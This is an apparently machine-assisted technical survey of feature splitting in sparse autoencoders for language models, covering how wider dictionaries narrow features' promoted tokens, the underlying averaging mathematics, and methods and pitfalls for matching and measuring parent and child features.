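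As an example of a merge, suppose that a narrow dictionary has one feature for "the" in mathematics and another for articles in physics papers. A wider dictionary might have a feature for "the" in mathematical physics, which would overlap with both of these parent features. The tokens it promotes could include some from each parent's list, so they need not be a subset of either list. If it were compared with only one parent, some of its predictions would look new even though they came from the other.

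Some ways of matching features can't reveal merges. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces splits by matching each feature in a wider dictionary to the feature in a narrower dictionary with the most similar decoder direction. Its SAEs describe embeddings of scientific abstracts, so there are no next-token predictions to compare, but the matching rule would work for language models too. Because the rule gives every child exactly one parent, the links between two widths will look like a tree even if many features in the wider dictionary resemble several features in the narrower one.

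The same rule also assigns parents to features that have none. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries, but nothing related to them in the same neighbourhood of the 1-million dictionary. A wider dictionary can evidently add features for new concepts as well as split existing features. If a researcher matched an earthquake feature to its nearest neighbour in the 1-million dictionary, the two lists of promoted tokens would differ, but splitting would not be the cause.

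### Apostrophes, hyphens and initial letters

Studies of other models offer partial evidence, but they usually lack either the parent feature or a comparison between it and the finer features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the residual streams of small Pythia models. They measured a feature's effect on the output by ablating it, so their measurements include its effects through later layers. Their feature 556 fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the logit of a following "s", as in possessives and "let's". It also lowers about 12,000 other logits, most of them only slightly.

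Feature 556 fires on only some apostrophes. Two other features cover apostrophes in words like "I'll" and in words like "don't". Another fires on apostrophes after the letter O and predicts the rest of "O'Brien", "O'Connor" or "O'clock". The division makes sense for prediction, because an "s" is likely after "Dave'" and very unlikely after "O'". A single apostrophe feature would have to promote all of these endings at once. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't match these features to a more general one in a narrower dictionary, so their example only suggests what an apostrophe feature might split into.

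A small replication, *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*, does include the parent feature. It uses another one-layer model, gelu-1l. In a 512-feature SAE, feature 240 fires on hyphens in phrases such as "single-camera", "long-standing" and "60-day". Its most promoted tokens are "digit", "second", "person", "quarter" and "degree", followed by others such as "lap" and "month". A 4,096-feature SAE for the same model has a more specific feature for hyphens after words that express a count, as in "multi-disciplinary" and "single-spaced". The write-up describes this feature's promoted tokens only as words that make sense after "multi-".

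The tokens at the top of the parent feature's list seem to reflect only one of the contexts in which it fires. "Digit", "second" and "quarter" go well after a number, as in "three-digit" or "30-second", but badly after "long-". A child feature for one of the other contexts could therefore promote tokens that are far from the top of the parent's list.

The replication also shows that a wider dictionary doesn't always produce a given split. Ordinary training of a 4,096-feature SAE didn't reliably split feature 240, but training only on tokens where that feature was strongly active split it with several random seeds. One run with a modified loss found two of the three expected hyphen features, but not the one for hyphens after a number. A child feature may therefore be missing from a wider dictionary because of the training run rather than the model.

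*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing outputs in a larger model. It describes features that raise or lower the logits of many tokens with the same first letter. The examples come from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25), where few steps remain between a feature and the logits. One feature fires on 14% of all tokens and mainly affects tokens that start with C, including "CC", "Cs" and "c". Another fires on 0.6% of tokens and mainly affects those that start with "cu", such as "Cur", "cur" and "CUR". Similar narrow features exist for "br" and "sl".

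When this feature splits, the promoted tokens narrow by spelling, whereas those of the mathematical features narrow by topic. Of the 100 tokens that each feature affects most, 93 begin with C for the broad feature and 91 for the narrow one. The features differ in the second letter of their tokens, so counting first letters would miss the difference.

The two features belong to the same dictionary, so the specific one hasn't replaced the general one. Sun and colleagues didn't trace them across dictionaries of different widths. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that when a general feature survives alongside specific ones, it may fail to fire in some of the cases it appears to cover.

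### Larger models

For larger models, no one has yet published a systematic comparison of the tokens that parent features promote with those their children promote. Templeton and colleagues found splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary becomes two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. They identified the children by the closeness of their decoder directions and by the text on which they fire, but didn't report which tokens each one promotes.

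"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested what features do to the output by setting single features to very high values. With a Golden Gate Bridge feature from the widest dictionary set to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With a transport infrastructure feature from the narrowest dictionary set to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. These results may not show a general prediction becoming more specific through splitting, because the paper doesn't present the two features as parent and child, and the difference in strength could account for some of the difference in behaviour.

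Other work on larger models discusses splitting but doesn't compare the predicted tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that a smaller share of features passed its tests for a dominant effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama dictionary has 32,768 features and the Gemma dictionary has 16,384, and the paper suggests splitting as one possible reason for the lower share. If two features in a wide dictionary together represent what one feature does in a narrow dictionary, each has only part of the original effect.

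A feature that adds 3 to a token's logit might split into two that add 1.5 each. Both might promote the same tokens as the original, but more weakly. In the mathematical family, by contrast, separate features cover separate topics. The paper argues that this kind of split can happen but doesn't show a matched parent and children that behave this way.

Some splits may make no difference to the output. Shi and colleagues describe a possible case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where a sentence contains two names, one of them repeated, and the model must continue with the other. The names can first appear in only two orders, yet an SAE spread this information over at least ten features, each of which fires on a small set of prompts with no obvious common theme. The survey found no study that establishes distinct causal roles for these features. They might all have the same effect on the next-token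 prediction, in which case splitting would have produced more features without making their predictions more specific.

The most systematic recent test of feature families examined their geometry. In *HiPACE*, Zhang (2026) took groups of concepts such as fruit, apple, banana and pear from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured the relation between parent and child decoder directions in SAEs for Pythia-160m. The results followed the predicted order on families held back for testing (partial correlation of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11), and random groupings of siblings didn't reproduce this. The test avoids relying on hand-picked examples, but the geometry of decoder directions doesn't show whether the apple feature promotes fewer tokens than the fruit feature, or which tokens it promotes.

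In *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*, Bloom published a set of SAEs on Neuronpedia for studying splitting. Researchers could match features across these dictionaries and directly compare the promoted tokens for thousands of families, including those where nothing interesting happens.

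## Why would a wider dictionary give narrower predictions?

A narrow dictionary has too few features to give every activation pattern its own direction, so one feature has to cover several similar patterns, and its direction ends up near their average. Multiplying that direction by a matrix gives the feature's logit weights, so they are also near an average. Averaging preserves the weights of tokens that all the patterns promote and dilutes the weights of tokens that only one pattern promotes. In a wider dictionary, each pattern can have its own feature, and the tokens specific to that pattern again rank among the feature's highest logit weights.

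### Why splitting lowers the loss

Suppose a feature with activation $f$ has to rebuild a pattern of length $a$, and the angle between the pattern and the feature's direction is $\theta$. The SAE's loss on that token is

$$a^2 - 2af\cos\theta + f^2 + \lambda f$$

The best activation is $f = a\cos\theta - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If the feature fires, the loss is then

$$a^2 - \left(a\cos\theta - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

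The loss is smallest when the feature points exactly along the pattern. A single feature can't do this for several patterns, so each pattern needs its own. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is 0.58 for a shared feature with $\cos\theta = 0.75$ and 0.19 for a dedicated one. The dedicated feature has a slightly higher L1 penalty because it fires more strongly, but its reconstruction error is much lower. Only one feature is active on the token in either case.

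A wider dictionary could instead keep the general feature and add others for what is distinctive about each pattern, but this would be less sparse. A pattern of length 1 at the same angle has a component of 0.75 along the general direction and 0.66 perpendicular to it. Two features could rebuild it perfectly with a total activation of 1.41, while one dedicated feature needs only 1. In a TopK SAE, the pair would also use two of the $k$ places. *C²R* (2026) proves that if the reconstructions are equally good, both the L1 penalty and TopK favour the split features. This is why the children tend to replace the parent.

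Splitting can keep lowering the loss well beyond the first few children. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that with enough features, the loss is lowest when every ray of data has its own feature. A ray is a set of activation vectors that point in the same direction from the SAE's bias. In the notation used here, an extra feature can lower the loss as long as the reconstruction error on some activation vector is longer than $\lambda/2$, so a larger penalty $\lambda$ stops the splitting sooner.

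Splitting can lower a dictionary's loss even when the data contain no finer features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tested this on artificial data made of two round clouds of points, which two features would naturally describe. According to Shi and colleagues, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. The extra features divided up random noise. If a language model's features split in this way, there would be no reason to expect more topical predictions.

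All these arguments concern the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known features. None recovered the full set, and none merged features the way theory predicts an optimal SAE would. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature. Dorrell, however, tested an SAE for a real language model, GPT-2 Small. He derived conditions that pairs of features must satisfy in any optimal dictionary, and found no violations among 14 million pairs. The theory seems a reasonable guide to the direction in which training pushes, although meeting these conditions doesn't prove that the dictionary is optimal.

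The encoder sets another limit, because a dedicated feature only helps if it fires on the right pattern. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that some sets of activations can't be separated by such boundaries, however many features there are. When similar patterns can be separated, their encoder directions may have to differ more than their decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their three base64 features, which had similar decoder directions but encoder directions that were further apart.

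### One direction for eight patterns

An idealised example shows how the averaging works. Suppose $n$ children have decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{d}_n$ of length one, and every pair of directions has the same cosine similarity $c > 0$. The children fire one at a time, equally often and equally strongly. No real family is this regular, and the calculation also ignores the SAE's bias and the L1 penalty.

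If a narrow dictionary has a single feature for all of them, with direction $\mathbf{u}$, that feature can rebuild a share $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)^2$ of child $i$'s squared length. The best $\mathbf{u}$ makes the average share as large as possible, and it points along the mean of the children:

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Along the mean, the average share is $(1+(n-1)c)/n$. Any perpendicular direction does worse: at most $(1-c)/n$. The single feature therefore leaves unexplained a share of

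$$1 - \frac{1+(n-1)c}{n} = \frac{(n-1)(1-c)}{n}$$

With eight children, this is 44% at a cosine of 0.5 but only 9% at a cosine of 0.9, so the SAE gains much less by splitting a tight cluster. If two clusters are equally common and equally strong, we expect the looser one to split at a smaller dictionary width.

The mean $\mathbf{m}$ of the children's directions is shorter than each child's direction because they partly cancel. With eight children and a cosine similarity of 0.5 between each pair, the mean has length 0.75, and its cosine similarity with each child is also 0.75. The parent's direction is the mean scaled to length 1, $\mathbf{m}/0.75$, so the parent fires at 0.75 when a child's pattern occurs at strength 1. Its contribution to the activations is then exactly $\mathbf{m}$, whichever child's pattern occurred.

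### What averaging does to the list of tokens

Logit weights are linear in the decoder direction, so the parent's contribution to the logit of token $k$ is the average of what the children would contribute:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_{ik}$$

Suppose the eight children are features for "the" in eight fields. All have a weight of 1.5 on some generic tokens, and each has a weight of 4 on the tokens of its own field and 0 on those of the other fields.

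| Tokens | One child's weight | Parent's contribution | Parent's weight per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The child's own field | 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Each other field | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The child's list starts with tokens from its own field, while the parent's starts with generic tokens. The generic tokens have the same value in both dictionaries. They top the parent's list only because each specialised token falls from 4 in the child to 0.5 in the parent, where seven of the eight fields contribute nothing to it. The mathematical family follows this pattern, with the general feature promoting "denominator" and one of the finer features promoting "Lagrangian".

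The last column gives the values read directly from the weights. They are a third larger than the contributions because the parent's direction has length one but the parent fires at only 0.75. Someone comparing the published weights would see the generic tokens fall from 2.0 in the parent to 1.5 in the child, although the effect on their logits hasn't changed. The order within each list is reliable, but comparing sizes across dictionaries requires multiplying the weights by typical activations.

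The number of children matters too. With only two, the specialised tokens would average 2 and rank above the generic ones, so the parent's list would be a mixture of both fields. With these weights, the generic tokens reach the top only if there are at least three children. Tokens shared by some of the fields can also rank above the generic ones. For example, a word with a weight of 4 in four of the eight fields averages 2. This kind of partial sharing might explain why "theorem" is near the top of the general mathematical feature's list.

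### Averaged logits are not averaged predictions

One might expect the parent's predictions to be a blend of the children's, as if someone knew that the text was mathematical but not which field it came from. That blend would be the arithmetic mean of the children's probabilities. The parent averages logits instead, and the softmax turns an average of logits into a geometric mean. If $p_i(k)$ is the probability of token $k$ when child $i$ is active, and the rest of the model contributes the same logits throughout, then replacing the child with the parent gives

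$$p_{\text{parent}}(k) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(k)^{1/n}$$

This holds because averaging the logits averages the logarithms of the probabilities, apart from a constant that the softmax removes. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same identity to combine the outputs of several image classifiers. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the geometric average the logarithmic opinion pool and the arithmetic average the linear pool, two standard ways to merge forecasts.

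The difference is large for tokens that only one child promotes. A logit weight of 4 multiplies a token's odds relative to unaffected tokens by about 55. If one child does this and the other seven leave the odds unchanged, the arithmetic mean of the eight factors is 7.7 and the geometric mean is 1.6. For the generic tokens, both means are 4.5. An arithmetic mean would therefore boost specialised tokens more than generic ones, while the geometric mean boosts them less.

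To turn these factors into probabilities, suppose that without any of these features the generic tokens together have a probability of 10%, the tokens of each field have 1%, and everything else has 82%:

| Tokens | Without the feature | With the right child | Arithmetic mean of the children | With the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10% | 24% | 24% | 32% |
| The text's own field | 1% | 29% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
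| Each other field | 1% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Everything else | 82% | 44% | 44% | 59% |

A token gets a high probability in a geometric mean only if most of the children support it, so the parent hardly raises the specialised tokens. Even someone who didn't know which field the text came from should give each of them about 4%. A parent's list of promoted tokens can therefore understate the model's knowledge of the specialised vocabulary. The model still has the full activation pattern, and only the narrow dictionary's description of it leaves out the field.

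The training objectives explain the mismatch. A language model is trained to assign high probability to the next token, so the best guess when the field is unknown is the arithmetic mean of the fields' next-token probabilities. The SAE is trained to reduce the squared distance between activations and their reconstructions, so the best compromise is an average of vectors.

### Children of unequal frequency and strength

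When the children differ, the best single direction is still a combination of theirs, but an unequal one. Each child is weighted by how often it fires times the square of its strength. The effect on the parent is greater than those weights suggest, because as its direction turns towards the dominant child, it also turns away from the others.

Suppose one of the eight children fires twice as strongly as the rest, with everything else as before. It then supplies 43% of the combination, compared with 12.5% when all are equal. On the scale where generic tokens have a weight of 1.5, its field's tokens rise from 0.5 to 1.7, and the other seven fields' tokens fall to 0.3. The parent's list now starts with one field's vocabulary, even though the parent fires in all eight fields. A child that fired four times as often at normal strength would have the same effect.

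The hyphen feature in gelu-1l might have a similar explanation. It fires on various hyphens, but the tokens it promotes most are those likely to follow a hyphen after a number. Perhaps such hyphens are more common in the training text or produce stronger activations. *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* doesn't report the frequencies that would settle this.

If one child already dominates a parent feature's token list, that child's own list will seem only slightly narrower than the parent's. The rarer children will seem to promote entirely new tokens, because averaging had pushed their tokens far down the parent's list.

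The example also assumes that the children never fire together. If they do, a limit on how many features may be active can be another reason that mixed directions give a lower squared error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) works through a case in which two true features often occur together but the SAE may use only one of its own features at a time. An SAE feature that mixes the two in a ratio of 60 to 40 has an expected error of 0.15, compared with 0.40 for a feature that represents only one of them. Chanin and colleagues use the term "hedging" for a related kind of merging in narrow dictionaries.

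### The ideal features behind the dictionaries

The calculation takes the eight children as given. To explain where they come from, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE would find with no limit on its dictionary size. Many of these features would form tight clusters, with the features in each cluster pointing in nearly the same direction. A narrow dictionary can't represent every member of a cluster, so it would have one less specific feature that covers roughly the whole cluster.

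If this is right, dictionaries of different widths show the same features at different resolutions, and a small dictionary is a summary of the model's features. Choosing the "correct" width would then matter less than it might seem. This would help with large models, where a complete dictionary may take too much compute to train.

Features for related contexts cluster in the one-layer model, although the toy models of superposition had suggested that features spread out to avoid interfering with each other. Bricken and colleagues found these clusters when they drew a two-dimensional map of the feature directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2. Their main explanation, which they call "action sharing", is that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. For example, most features that fire on a full stop should promote tokens that start with a space and a capital letter, whatever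 the surrounding text is about. The model can produce that shared prediction with similar neuron values each time.

This would explain both parts of the narrowing. The shared part of the output makes the children similar enough for one feature to represent them all, and it is also the part that remains in the parent's list. The children differ only slightly in activation space, so their differences appear only when the dictionary is wide enough.

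*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) gives some theoretical support. It shows that, under idealised conditions, training on next tokens makes the final vectors for two contexts point the same way if the same set of tokens can follow both, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ. The effect appeared in a four-layer transformer trained on simplified stories with a vocabulary of only 104 tokens. In a 12-layer transformer, contexts with no possible next tokens in common had vectors with little correlation. The theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but real language models usually have many times more tokens than residual stream dimensions.

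Their result also concerns the input vectors to the unembedding matrix, which come one step after the MLP neurons in the one-layer model. Similar neuron patterns must produce similar logits, but similar logits can come from very different neuron patterns, because the MLP's output matrix discards most of the 512 dimensions. Action sharing is therefore a claim about how the model uses its neurons, and it can't be derived from the algebra.

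Clusters can also form in a network that doesn't predict next tokens. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia and then recover them. When the network had only 200 numbers to store a list drawn from 10,000 possible words, related words such as verbs, proper names and sports terms formed clusters. Words that often appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can have overlapping directions because the presence of one helps the network recover the other. The clusters weakened when the network had 800 numbers, but returned when training also penalised large weights.

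Clusters in a map are therefore weak evidence for action sharing on their own. But the mechanism Prieto and colleagues describe depends on features being active together, and many of the children in a split are not. For example, the base64 features for letters and digits mostly fire on different tokens, and a "the" in an algebra text is not also a "the" in a physics text. Similar outputs seem a more natural explanation for why such features are close, although they could also be close because each combines the same few simpler features.

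### A summary or a selection?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also start from an underlying set of features but reach a different view of small dictionaries. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most prevalent true features more or less intact, and that larger dictionaries recover more of the true features. A small dictionary would then contain a subset of the true features rather than blends of them. They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features.

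This suggests that splitting could be the exception, at least in embedding models. There is no reason to expect features that persist at every width to change their predictions. However, the matches are between features, not their predictions, and embedding models don't predict next tokens, so the result doesn't directly measure how often promoted tokens narrow.

The two views may apply to different groups of features. In the example with eight children and $\lambda = 0.2$, a single feature along the children's average direction lowers the mean loss by 0.42, while a feature along one child lowers it by 0.24. The average does better because the children are similar. If they were perpendicular, the average would lower the loss by only 0.06, and a feature along one child would lower it by 0.10. An SAE with too few features should therefore merge near-duplicates into one feature, but represent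 some unrelated concepts properly and leave others out. The theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes that small sets of feature directions are far from redundant, which becomes harder to satisfy as clusters get tighter.

### How much of the narrowing is just linear algebra?

If the parent's direction is a weighted average of the children's, its contributions to the logits are the same weighted average of theirs. The parent can't promote a token that none of its children promote, and it can't raise any token's logit by more than the child that raises it most. If only one of many equally weighted children promotes a token, the parent promotes it much less than that child does, if at all. This would also be true of the scrambled transformer, whose features had no sensible relation to the tokens they promoted.

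Linear algebra doesn't guarantee that the finer features promote different tokens, and the base64 features for letters and digits mostly promote the same ones. Predictions narrow only if the model's activations differ between contexts and those differences affect the logits. They narrow by topic only if the tokens those differences promote belong to the same topics as the contexts where the finer features fire.

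Bricken and colleagues give a reason to expect this of a language model. Suppose the model represented "the" and "physics text" as two independent features. Its logits would then be the sum of two fixed lists, one for words that follow "the" and one for words common in physics. The physics feature would give "Lagrangian" the same boost after every word in a physics paper, even after words it rarely follows. With a separate pattern for "the" in physics, the model can promote "Lagrangian" strongly only where it is likely. Such patterns would help a model predict the next token, but the argument doesn't show how many a given model has learned.

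Bricken and colleagues found that the effects of the many " P" features on the logits differ with the context. If so, a single " P" feature would average together the endings of many different words and predict none of them well. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), however, cites these features as an example of undesirable splitting, which uses up the dictionary without explaining more.

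## How can the narrowing be measured?

Predictions narrowed when the mathematical "the" feature split but hardly changed when the base64 feature did. To find out which outcome is more common, researchers would have to compare thousands of parent features with their children. This requires a rule for deciding which features are a parent's children and a measure of how narrow a feature's predictions are. With the obvious choices for both, researchers can miss real narrowing or find it where there is none.

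### Matching by direction

The rule that takes the least compute compares decoder directions, because their cosine similarity depends only on the SAEs' weights. In the idealised family of eight children with pairwise cosines of 0.5, each child has a cosine of 0.75 with the parent. If the pairwise cosines are 0.3, this falls to 0.62. A cutoff of 0.7 would find every child in the first family and none in the second.

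Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour avoids the cutoff, but it also matches features that have no parent. O'Neill and colleagues found that nearest neighbours became less similar as the number of features and the number active at once increased. Some features in the larger dictionaries had little in common with their nearest match, either in meaning or in the abstracts that activated them.

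A decoder direction also contains no information about when its feature fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity in direction and similarity in firing don't limit each other, even for SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly. Features with perpendicular directions can fire on all the same tokens, and features with the same direction can fire on entirely different ones. The second case could be a split in which siblings add the same vector on different tokens.

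A high cosine is still useful evidence that two features are related. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether cosine similarity reveals which features affect each other from one layer of Pythia-160M to the next. They removed features from an MLP's output and measured the change in features of the residual stream just after it. When the cosine was at least 0.7, 70% of the tested cases showed a strong effect. But in 62% of all cases with a strong effect, the affected feature had a cosine below 0.4 both with the removed feature and with the earlier residual stream feature that the test paired with it. These percentages compare features from different points in the model, so they don't carry over to comparisons between dictionaries of different widths, but they do suggest that a low cosine is weak evidence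 that two features are unrelated.

### Matching by activation

The alternative is to compare when features fire. Suvorikova and colleagues work out what to expect from an ideal split, in which the children divide the parent's tokens among themselves and each fires exactly as strongly as the parent did. Let a feature's energy be its average squared activation. The cosine similarity between the parent's activations and those of child $i$ is then

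$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{energy of child } i}{\text{energy of the parent}}}$$

At a cutoff of 0.4, a child would need at least 16% of the parent's energy, so at most six children could qualify, even in a perfect split. Bricken and colleagues' masked similarity removes this limit because it can be calculated without the tokens where the child is off.

However, the mask makes it too easy for broad features to qualify as parents. Suppose a feature fires at constant strength on a random 20% of tokens. It will also fire on about 20% of any rare feature's tokens, which gives a masked similarity of about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. That is above the cutoff of about 0.4, so the feature would count as a parent of nearly every rare feature in the wider dictionary.

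Computing the similarity once on each feature's tokens and keeping the larger value creates a second problem. If a narrow dictionary's feature fires on 100 tokens, and a wide dictionary's feature fires on those 100 and 900 others, the similarity on the first feature's tokens can be 1, even though the supposed child fires on ten times as many tokens as its parent. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares features across language models, keeps the positions where only one of the two features fires, because dropping them would hide real disagreement. In a split, the parent should often fire without a given child, so those tokens can be left out, but the measure should count tokens where the child fires without its parent, because they show real disagreement.

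A one-way measure avoids this second problem. O'Neill and colleagues divide the number of texts on which two features fire together by the number on which one of them fires. They used this to find families within a single dictionary, but it would also work across widths, as the share of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires. Comparing that share with how often the parent fires in general would correct for broad features, since a parent that fires on 20% of all tokens should fire on about 20% of the child's tokens by chance.

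Researchers also have to decide how many partners a feature may have. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which matches features between models of different sizes, tries two rules. The first repeatedly pairs the two most correlated features that are still unmatched, so each feature gets at most one partner. Applied to splitting, this rule would match each parent to only one child. The second rule lets several features share a partner, so a parent could have several children. Each child could still have only one parent, so the rule would miss merges.

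Suvorikova and colleagues remove both restrictions by treating matching as a transport problem. They scale the total energy of each dictionary's features to 1, then look for a plan that moves all of one dictionary's energy onto the other's features. Each move carries a penalty, which is smaller between features that fire together, and they choose the plan with the lowest total penalty. This plan can divide a parent's energy among several children and fill one child from several parents. They tried the method on SAEs with 64 to 6,144 features, for four small language models. In the smallest model, which writes simple children's stories, one feature had the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". It sent 98.75% of its energy to a feature with the same top tokens in another SAE, but supplied only 54.76% of the energy that feature received, so the receiving feature apparently covers more. Suvorikova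 and colleagues caution that such fractions don't show that two features have equal effects on the model's output.

### Why not correlate the whole lists?

Once features are matched, the simplest way to compare their predictions would be to correlate their logit weights over the whole vocabulary. Suvorikova and colleagues give a good theoretical reason to look at these weights. They prove that if the output depends linearly on the activations, as it nearly does in the one-layer model, the similarity of two features' effects equals the similarity of their activations multiplied by the cosine between their raw logit weights.

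Correlating two features' logit weights can give a badly misleading result. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size for transformers A and B, which differ only in their random starting point. The Arabic script feature A/1/3450 has a close counterpart in the dictionary for B, and the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91. Their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23, although both features clearly promote Arabic tokens.

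An even stranger pair of features, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, fires on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features promote the full stop that follows "pone", which is the only token with a high logit weight in both models. All the other tokens have small weights, which the authors attribute to interference.

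Such weights are hard to avoid. A feature of the one-layer model affects the logits through a vector of only 128 numbers. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so this vector can't be perpendicular to the unembedding rows of all the unrelated tokens. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.09. A feature that strongly promotes one token will therefore slightly promote or suppress thousands of others. This may barely harm the model's predictions, because most of those tokens are already implausible for other reasons.

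A made-up example shows how much this matters for narrow features. Suppose two models with 50,000-token vocabularies have the same feature, which adds 20 units to the logits of the same group of tokens in both. Every token's weight also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, independent between the models. The correlation between the two models' lists of weights is 0.94 if the feature promotes 2,000 tokens, 0.61 if it promotes 200, and 0.14 if it promotes 20. With a single promoted token, it is below 0.01, and chance patterns in the noise can make it negative. Whole-list correlations therefore make narrow features look less reproducible than broad ones, even if each feature promotes the same tokens in both models.

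For a parent and child in the same model, interference can instead raise the correlation, possibly more than shared predictions do. Both lists come from multiplying a decoder direction by the same matrices, so if the two directions are similar, much of the interference will be too.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference a central obstacle to understanding a model from its weights alone. They studied how a model processes particular examples instead, mainly to avoid interference. Ignoring small weights only partly solves the problem, because both helpful and harmful weights between a transformer's parts can be of any size.

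### Scoring only the tokens that come next

Bricken and colleagues compare features using attribution scores. A feature's attribution score is its activation multiplied by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. They compute this score at a random sample of positions and stack the results into an attribution vector. They treat two features as similar if their attribution vectors are correlated.

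The "pone" features show why this works. A full stop nearly always follows "pone", so almost every nonzero score uses the weight for the full stop, which is high in both models. Across the dictionary, features with similar activations also tended to have similar attribution vectors, and the authors concluded that features that fire together in the two models help predict the same tokens.

That agreement is partly built in, because activations are one of the two factors in the score. If a feature had the same weight for every token that follows it, its attribution vector would be a scaled copy of its activations. The comparison is therefore more informative for features whose next tokens vary than for features like "pone".

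To compare a parent with its child, the scores should come only from tokens where the child fires, since the parent's scores elsewhere would swamp the comparison. One could then ask which next tokens account for the feature's total positive score. If token $k$ accounts for a share $s_k$, a suitable count is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

This count equals 1 if a single token accounts for everything, and 10 if ten tokens contribute equally. Fewer different words follow "the" in physics papers than in all mathematical writing, so the count would fall even if parent and child had identical logit weights. Computing it for both features on the child's tokens controls for this, because the text is the same and any difference must come from the features.

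### The shape of the logit weights

Attribution scores ignore every token that a feature promotes but that doesn't come next in the sample. To describe the whole list without comparing it token by token, one can treat the logit weights as a statistical distribution. With $V$ tokens, mean weight $\bar v$ and standard deviation $s$, two standard measures of shape are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_k \left(\frac{v_k - \bar v}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_k \left(\frac{v_k - \bar v}{s}\right)^4$$

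The standard deviation measures how widely the weights vary. Skewness is positive if the long tail is on the side of promoted tokens and negative if it is on the side of suppressed tokens. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and grows when a few weights lie very far from the rest.

In an SAE for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these numbers help to pick out three kinds of feature:

- Prediction features have positive skewness and promote a recognisable set of tokens, such as numbers or verbs of one form. The most extreme have high kurtosis and a low standard deviation, and promote only a few tokens, such as closing brackets.
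- Suppression features have negative skewness and mainly push tokens down.
- Partition features have a high standard deviation and low kurtosis. They raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for example according to whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter.

The boundaries between the classes are loose, and some suppression features may be partition features that apply in a narrower context. But the classes matter for splitting, because counting promoted tokens would misdescribe a parent or child feature that mainly suppresses tokens.

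It is tempting to read high kurtosis as narrowness. The made-up features from above, with 20 units of promotion and noise of 1 unit, show why this can fail:

| Promoted tokens | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 95 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 21 |

Kurtosis rises and then falls as the feature narrows. Twenty tokens are such a small part of the vocabulary that the noise largely determines the average, so a parent with 200 promoted tokens could have higher kurtosis than a child with 20. Counting the weights more than five noise standard deviations above the median gives the right answer in all three cases. With real features, the noise has to be estimated from the middle of the distribution, and several cutoffs are worth trying because the boundary can be gradual, as it is for base64.

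### Testing whole sets of tokens

A feature page usually shows only the ten or so tokens that the feature promotes most, which can make the feature look narrower than it is. For example, the top ten for feature 89 in the same GPT-2 Small SAE suggested that it promotes tokens made of a space and two capital letters. The full distribution shows that it generally promotes all-caps tokens of any length, and on real text it also improves predictions when the next token is a longer all-caps one. If feature 89 were one of the finer features in a splitting study, judging it by its top ten would exaggerate the narrowing.

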